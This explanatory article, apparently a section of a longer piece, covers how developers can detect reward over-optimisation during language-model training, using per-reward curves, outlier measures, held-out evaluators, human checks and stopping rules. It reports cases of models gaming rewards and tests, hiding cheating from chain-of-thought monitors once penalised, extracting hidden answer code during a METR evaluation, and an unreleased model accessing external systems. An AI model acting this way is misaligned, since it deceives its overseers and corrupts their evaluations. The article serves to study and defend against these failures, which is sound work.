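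The re-ranking was exploratory and drew on only about twenty tweets, roughly half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study also measured reactions to single tweets at one moment. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that ran for up to three months and found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on hostility between political camps.

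### The weight on a reply

The more recent *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to identifying which component of the engagement score causes trouble. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They asked each user how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and care for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Then they calculated rank correlations, which are 1 when two orderings match exactly and −1 when one reverses the other.

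People's values fairly closely matched those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30). The values the algorithm promoted among those posts were slightly opposed to their own (−0.15), more so for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

The suspected cause is the weight on replies. Likes and reposts correlated with people's stated values in both parties (0.22 to 0.41). Replies had almost no correlation with those values for Republicans (0.06) and a slightly negative one for Democrats (−0.07), perhaps because people often reply in order to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If replies had 27 times the weight of every other kind of engagement, about two-thirds of the total score would come from the action that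 least reflects what people say they value.

The evidence for this attractive explanation is thin. The personal engagement data contain only 961 labelled events from 149 people, so if the 6.8% share for replies applies to them, the reply figures are based on only about 65 events. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

### Was the change of weights to blame?

Each of these products got worse in a way that its metrics missed, and each time the first or clearest warning came from people rather than from the metrics. It's much harder to prove that a particular weight caused the decline.

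OpenAI's April update combined at least three changes: user feedback (the thumbs signal), memory and fresher data. Three changes that can each be included or left out give eight possible models. Testing each change separately covers only the original and the three models with one change, so it can't show how the changes interact. OpenAI doesn't report training a model with everything except the thumbs signal. Comparing a few such runs with the full update on the same sycophancy test would show how much that signal contributed. OpenAI got further in the goblin investigation, where it compared the reward's scores for responses to the same task. But its evidence that the behaviour spread to other settings is that two rates rose together, and it doesn't describe a run without the reward.

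A company that ranks posts can test a weight more easily by giving different users different formulas. Facebook may well have done this. Gizmodo's index of the leaked papers includes one called *Surveying The 2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout*, and a holdout is normally a group of users who stay on an older version. But if Peretti was right that publishers responded to the formula by producing more divisive posts, those posts reached users in both groups, and comparing the groups would underestimate the harm. Cutting the weight might not undo the harm quickly either, because publishers would need time to change their habits again.

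The Twitter audit cleanly compares a feed ranked on ten kinds of engagement with an unranked feed. It didn't vary the weights, so it can't show whether a different mix of the same ten would have served people better.

These cases also can't tell us how often a new mix of metrics goes wrong. Companies rarely publish accounts of updates that went well, and they can't report failures that nobody noticed. OpenAI caught the flattery within days because it was blatant and many people use ChatGPT. A slower drift toward flattery, spread over several updates, might have passed every test that the April model passed.

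## What has to be measured to catch over-optimisation in time?

Developers can detect a slow decline during training, long before users complain, but only if they record more than the combined reward. It makes sense to add measurements roughly in order of the effort they take. The training program already calculates every reward, so plotting them separately takes almost no extra work. Measuring the model's text and the reward models takes some computing time. Human judgements are slow and expensive, but they come closest to the true objective.

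The invented log below covers six checkpoints of the mathematics model. The model's three equally weighted rewards are correctness (from an answer key), clarity (from a reward model) and brevity (1 − length/1,000, with length in tokens). The held-out win rate is how often people prefer the checkpoint's response to the starting model's. The last column shows when each measure crosses an alarm level that the developer set before the run.

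| Measure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined reward | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.58 | 1.77 | 1.97 | 2.12 | None |
| Correctness | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 5 |
| Clarity score | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | None |
| Brevity | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.84 | None |
| Wrong and under 200 tokens | 3% | 4% | 6% | 14% | 30% | 51% | 4 |
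| KL divergence (nats) | 3 | 7 | 12 | 18 | 26 | 37 | 6 |
| Average length (tokens) | 700 | 620 | 540 | 440 | 300 | 160 | 5 |
| Share of phrases that are distinct | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 5 |
| Spread between five clarity models | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | None |
| Latent-space outliers | 1% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 17% | 44% | 5 |
| Held-out win rate | 52% | 55% | 58% | 60% | 57% | 50% | 5 or 6 |
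| Empty headings, in 50 responses read | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 17 | 31 | 4 |

The combined reward rises throughout, but people like checkpoint 4 best. A developer who watched only the first row would keep checkpoint 6, which people like no better than the initial model.

### Separate rewards and reward profiles

Plotting a separate curve for each reward shows when one is rising at the expense of another. In the run that Yuan and colleagues tracked, accuracy collapsed in only five training steps and the combined reward hid it, so a developer should record every reward at every step. The curves should show raw scores, because changes in weights or normalisation can move the combined reward even if the model's behaviour stays the same. Scoring a fixed set of problems also helps, since a batch of unusually hard ones will lower correctness even if the model hasn't changed.

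In the log, the correctness alarm goes off at checkpoint 5, where the score has fallen 0.04 from its best value, more than the 0.03 allowed. If each figure averages 4,000 responses, the standard error of the fall is about 0.011, so the fall is unlikely to be chance. But separate curves can't reveal a faulty reward, so the clarity score's rise from 0.50 to 0.90 looks like the run's greatest success.

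Averages also don't show which rewards occur together. If half of the responses are right and half are short, all of the right responses may be short, or none of them may be. Counting the responses that earn each combination of rewards distinguishes these cases. Yuan and colleagues tracked the share of responses that were wrong but well formatted and within the length limit, which they call the shortcut ratio.

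The similar count of short wrong answers in the log crosses its 10% limit at checkpoint 4. Average correctness is still rising slightly then, because gains on easier problems make up for the guesses on hard ones. The developer therefore gets a warning from the count one checkpoint earlier than from the average.

The number of profiles doubles with every yes-or-no reward, so three rewards give 8 profiles and ten give 1,024. A developer can name a few suspicious profiles in advance and have the program report whichever others are growing fastest. Errors in the scores also make the counts wrong, for example when the answer key accepts a lucky guess as a right answer.

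### Divergence, length and variety

KL divergence is easy to track and useful for spotting bugs, but it is a poor guide to quality. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that it adds up changes in token probabilities without regard to their meaning. A policy can adopt a flattering tone while its divergence barely rises. In the log, the divergence grows smoothly and passes its budget of 30 nats only at checkpoint 6, too late to prevent the damage.

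Average answer length reveals padding and guessing. In the log, it falls below half its initial value at checkpoint 5. But length can also change for good reasons, such as when the model finds a neater method. Plotting length separately for right and wrong answers helps distinguish these cases. If only the wrong answers are getting shorter, the model may be giving up on hard problems.

A simple measure of variety is the number of distinct four-word phrases in a batch of responses divided by the total number of four-word phrases. It falls when the model starts to repeat a formula. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes such a case, in which the reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies and the policy exploited this until training collapsed. Apologies need not make responses much longer, but a list of the phrases whose use was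 growing fastest would have shown them spreading. Measuring variety is a poor way to detect shortcuts that take many forms, such as flattery tailored to each user.

### Signals from reward models

Developers can train against several reward models to make exploitation harder, and they can also measure how much the models disagree. Disagreement tends to grow when the policy writes responses unlike those in the training comparisons. In the log it hardly changes, because all five clarity models learned from the same comparisons and all overrate responses with a bold heading for every step. High disagreement is therefore a reason to investigate, but its absence is weak evidence that the policy isn't exploiting the reward models.

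A developer can also keep one reward model out of policy training and use it only as a test. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised the policy against only one of the models. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that model no longer carried over to the other. This test can reveal errors specific to one half of the data, but not a bias present in both halves, such as the annotators' preference for long answers.

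Stress tests check the scorer itself. Wang and colleagues describe one by Shihab and colleagues that alters the policy's responses during training, sometimes changing only the formatting and sometimes damaging the content. Suppose removing the headings lowers a clarity score by 0.20, while deleting a necessary step of the working lowers it by only 0.03. The score then depends mostly on layout. The test works well for formatting and length, but someone has to think of the right alteration, which is harder for a subtle fault in an argument.

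Other indicators come from inside the reward model. Before scoring a response, a reward model turns it into a list of numbers, which are its coordinates in a *latent space*. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model to keep only the information that helps predict human preferences. In that model's latent space, over-optimised responses tended to lie far from any of the starting model's responses.

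Their *Cluster Separation Index* measures this in three steps:

1. Group the tuned model's responses into clusters.
2. Find the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response by the starting model.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster, and add the results.

If 900 responses form a cluster at a distance of 0.1 and another 100 form one at a distance of 5, the index is 900 × 0.1 + 100 × 5 = 590. Most of that total comes from the small, distant cluster. When Miao and colleagues trained a policy against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high.

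A later version, in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), measures the share of responses that are outliers. It uses the *Mahalanobis distance*, which is how far a response lies from the average in units of the usual spread in each direction. Suppose the starting model's responses have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, and the two directions are unrelated. A response 2 units from the average in the first direction has an unremarkable squared distance of 1, but the same gap in the second direction gives 16. If the starting model's responses follow a normal distribution, only about one in 3,000 would have a squared distance that large.

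Miao and colleagues count a response as an outlier if the probability of a distance that large is below 1%. With ordinary reward models, the share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Hacked responses appeared as outliers across 4 language models and 15 datasets. In the log, the share jumps from 3% to 17% at checkpoint 5.

These results are promising, but the labels for hacked responses came from GPT-4 and were based on known faults, such as excessive caution, missing the point of the request and repetition. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about failures that nobody has described yet. A good response in a new style might also be an outlier. The method needs the special reward model, because outliers in the latent space of an ordinary reward model don't reliably indicate hacking. Miao, Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge some delay, since the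 developer must first generate and analyse responses to test prompts.

### A held-out evaluator and human readers

Unlike these measures, a held-out evaluator assesses whether the responses are good. It can be a person, another language model or a different kind of test. *EvalStop* (2026) compares stopping rules on a platform that runs many training jobs, and shows how badly the alternatives to a held-out evaluator can perform.

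| Stopping rule | Share of stops that were justified | Share of healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| At a fixed point in training | 57% | 64.5% |
| When the training loss levels off | Not comparable here | 24.7% |
| When a held-out evaluation deteriorates | 98.3% | 1.5% |

Waiting for the loss to level off caught only 38.3% of the runs with real reward hacking, because the loss levels off at a similar stage in runs without it. The held-out rule also reduced wasted computing by 21.8% compared with a similar system that never stopped early. The comparison assumes the evaluation reflects the true objective. If the evaluation misses the same problems as the reward, the rule will not stop the run.

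Someone should also read the responses, because every automatic measure depends on a guess about what might go wrong. By checkpoint 4 in the log, 6 of the 50 responses read have a bold heading for each step but no working underneath. The clarity models scored these responses highly, and nobody had thought to count empty headings.

Fifty responses are too few to find rare failures reliably. If 1% of responses have a serious fault, a sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing none of them. A reader would need about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The sample should include some responses chosen at random and some from those with the highest rewards, where exploits are most likely to occur. Readers should not know the scores or which checkpoint wrote each response, since either could influence their judgement.

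### What a human check costs

Suppose people compare each checkpoint's responses with the starting model's, and the developer wants to know whether the win rate has fallen from p₁ to p₂. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each checkpoint needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

comparisons. The two numbers in the first bracket come from the 5% level and the 80% chance. The table assumes that a comparison takes three minutes and that judges cost $40 an hour, so each comparison costs $2.

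| Fall in win rate | Comparisons per checkpoint | Hours | Cost per checkpoint | Cost for 20 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 57% | about 4,200 | 210 | $8,400 | $168,000 |
| 60% to 50% | about 380 | 19 | $760 | $15,200 |

The number of comparisons a test needs grows with the inverse square of the difference it has to detect, so one precise test takes as many comparisons as 11 coarse ones. But a coarse test with 380 comparisons has only about a 13% chance of detecting a fall to 57%. A precise test would probably detect the decline at checkpoint 5, one checkpoint earlier than a coarse test.

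Frequent small tests therefore usually catch a collapse but often miss a slow decline. A sensible schedule would include automatic measures at every step and a coarse human test every few checkpoints. The developer could save the precise tests for the final candidates and for any checkpoint where the automatic measures or coarse tests suggest a problem. In the log, the count of short wrong answers would trigger precise tests at checkpoints 4 and 5.

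Testing two checkpoints against each other takes fewer comparisons than testing each against the starting model. If the checkpoints beat the starting model 60% and 57% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies that the weaker checkpoint would beat the stronger about 47% of the time. Detecting this difference directly takes about 2,000 comparisons in total, instead of 4,200 for each checkpoint. The developer has to save the earlier checkpoint's responses, and the method is less reliable if people's preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model.

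Repeated testing also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, each test has a 2.5% chance of showing a fall that didn't happen. Over 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Repeating a failed test on new responses before acting would remove most of these false alarms with little extra testing.

### Why monitors wear out

The same noise inflates the measured win rate of the chosen checkpoint when the developer picks the one with the highest score. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest measured score will on average be 1.87 standard errors too high. With 380 comparisons per checkpoint and a true win rate of 60%, one standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the chosen checkpoint's measured win rate will average almost 65%. With 4,200 comparisons per checkpoint, the inflation is about 1.4 points. The inflation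 is smaller if the checkpoints differ in true quality, because noise then has less influence on which one is chosen.

The developer therefore needs a second test, with new prompts and new judgements, for the chosen checkpoint alone. If the result is disappointing and the developer tries another checkpoint, the second test becomes part of the selection too. Each time a developer uses a test to make a choice, its results become slightly less reliable, even if the model never trains on it.

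A monitor becomes unreliable much faster when it is used as a reward. Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. According to Wang and colleagues, Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that monitoring this reasoning detected reward hacking in programming tasks better than monitoring actions alone. But when training penalised the reasoning that the monitor flagged, models learned to hide their intentions and kept exploiting the tasks.

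To see why this can happen, suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds 30% of the time, a cheat always passes the test, and the penalty for reasoning that mentions cheating is 1.

| Behaviour | Average reward for the task | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Cheating, with reasoning that mentions it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheating, with reasoning that doesn't | 1 | 0 | 1 |

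The penalty removes open cheating, but silent cheating still earns the highest reward, and the developer loses the evidence. The developer could avoid this by stopping the run when the monitor finds cheating and then repairing the test.

Wang and colleagues also describe an alternative by Joglekar and colleagues, in which the model writes a separate report after finishing a task. Training rewards the report for honesty, whatever the task's score, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated. This removes the most obvious reason to hide cheating, but whatever judges the report's honesty is another proxy.

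By 2026, developers' stated practice was to keep visible reasoning out of the reward, but some had accidentally let graders score it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account of how this happened with some of its recent models. OpenAI presented evidence that the mistake hadn't made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for similar accidents, and warns that they can give a misleading picture of how well a model behaves. A developer who relies on monitoring a model's reasoning should therefore check what the graders can see.

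Ordinary rewards can weaken the monitor too. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and that monitoring only actions and final outputs worked far less well than monitoring the reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* gives length penalties as one reason to expect reasoning to become less informative. In the log, the reward for brevity cuts responses from 700 tokens to 160, which would leave a monitor with much less to read just as cheating became more likely. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that training on faulty rewards left monitors unable to identify most of the resulting reward hacking.

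### When a model games the evaluation

A capable model can find flaws in an evaluation during the test, even if the evaluation was kept out of training. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task didn't allow as cheating. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

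METR detected more cheating than with any public model it had evaluated in the same test setup, and the result depends heavily on how the cheating attempts are counted.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

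The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. If cheating counts as success, the result measures the ability to find flaws in the test. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest informative tasks, which explains the very wide interval.

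A developer can at least report the evaluation score under each treatment of cheating. If the scores are close, cheating makes little difference to the conclusion. If they are far apart, the developer should read the transcripts and repair the tasks before using the score to choose a checkpoint. This comparison only covers detected cheating. METR took some reassurance from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, and said it could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

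### Who may stop a run

A monitor is of little use if nobody has the authority to act on it. OpenAI launched its flattering GPT-4o update despite testers' unease, so it is better to decide before a run which alarms matter and who can stop it. That person should have no stake in the run finishing on time. Stopping at every alarm would be impractical, because ten measures, each with a 2% false alarm rate per checkpoint, would produce about four false alarms over 20 checkpoints. Under a more practical rule, one alarm might lead somebody to read 50 responses, and two alarms, or one confirmed by the reader, would stop the run.

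How quickly a developer should stop a run depends on what the model can do during training. If it only answers mathematics problems, the run can continue while people check, because discarding the later checkpoints wastes only computing time. An agent with access to other systems may do damage while the developer waits for more evidence. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, and the company then tightened its controls on network access and permissions.

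Pauses and monitoring can take substantial time and compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, while the company tested its safeguards and extended its monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* indicates how much compute the monitoring continues to use. OpenAI was mainly concerned with security rather than a badly chosen mix of rewards, but both problems require the authority to stop a run.

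Developers can also use the failures from a stopped run to improve the next set of tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed and that appeared only when staff used a long-running model. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

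### What to roll back to

Checkpoint 4 in the log is the best candidate for release if its lead holds on a test that has not yet been used. It may be a poor place to resume training, because 14% of its responses are already short and wrong. Wolf and colleagues found that policies that over-optimised in an early round rarely recovered, even with better reward models. Checkpoint 3 or the starting model may be safer, but resuming from any of the three with the same rewards would probably cause the same failure again.

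To make this possible, the developer has to save the model's parameters, the state of the training algorithm, the weights on the objectives, the versions of the reward models and the fixed test responses. The developer should also discard any later training data that the discarded checkpoints generated, since OpenAI's goblins may have spread from one model to the next through such data.

### A bad proxy or a bad weight?

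Before restarting, the developer needs to know what to change. People can help by rating responses from before and after the decline on each quality separately, without seeing the proxy scores.

| Finding | Likely fault | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| A score rose, but people see less of the quality it should measure | Bad proxy | Repair or remove the score |
| Each score agrees with people's ratings, but they prefer a different balance | Bad weight | Change the weights or use a gate |
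| Each score agrees with people's ratings, but every balance disappoints them | Missing quality | Add a measure of what is missing |
| An earlier checkpoint has a higher combined reward at the intended weights | Poor optimisation | Change the training method |

More than one row may apply. The combined reward in the log keeps rising, so training did increase the reward it was optimising. If people find 66% of checkpoint 4's responses clear but only 41% of checkpoint 6's, while the clarity score rises from 0.70 to 0.90, the score is a bad proxy for clarity. With 200 ratings of each checkpoint, that 25-point drop is about five standard errors, so this check needs far fewer ratings than measuring a small change in the win rate.

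Correctness needs a different check, because the program may have failed to extract answers from very terse responses. A mathematician can mark a sample by hand. If those marks agree with the program's, the fall in correctness from 0.51 to 0.38 is real, and the weight on correctness may be too low.

With weights of 1 on clarity and brevity, checkpoint 4 has the highest combined reward in the saved scores only if correctness has a weight above 6. Without the faulty clarity score, a weight above 3.5 is enough. A developer who only raised the weight to 7 would rank checkpoint 4 first, but the next run would still reward empty headings.
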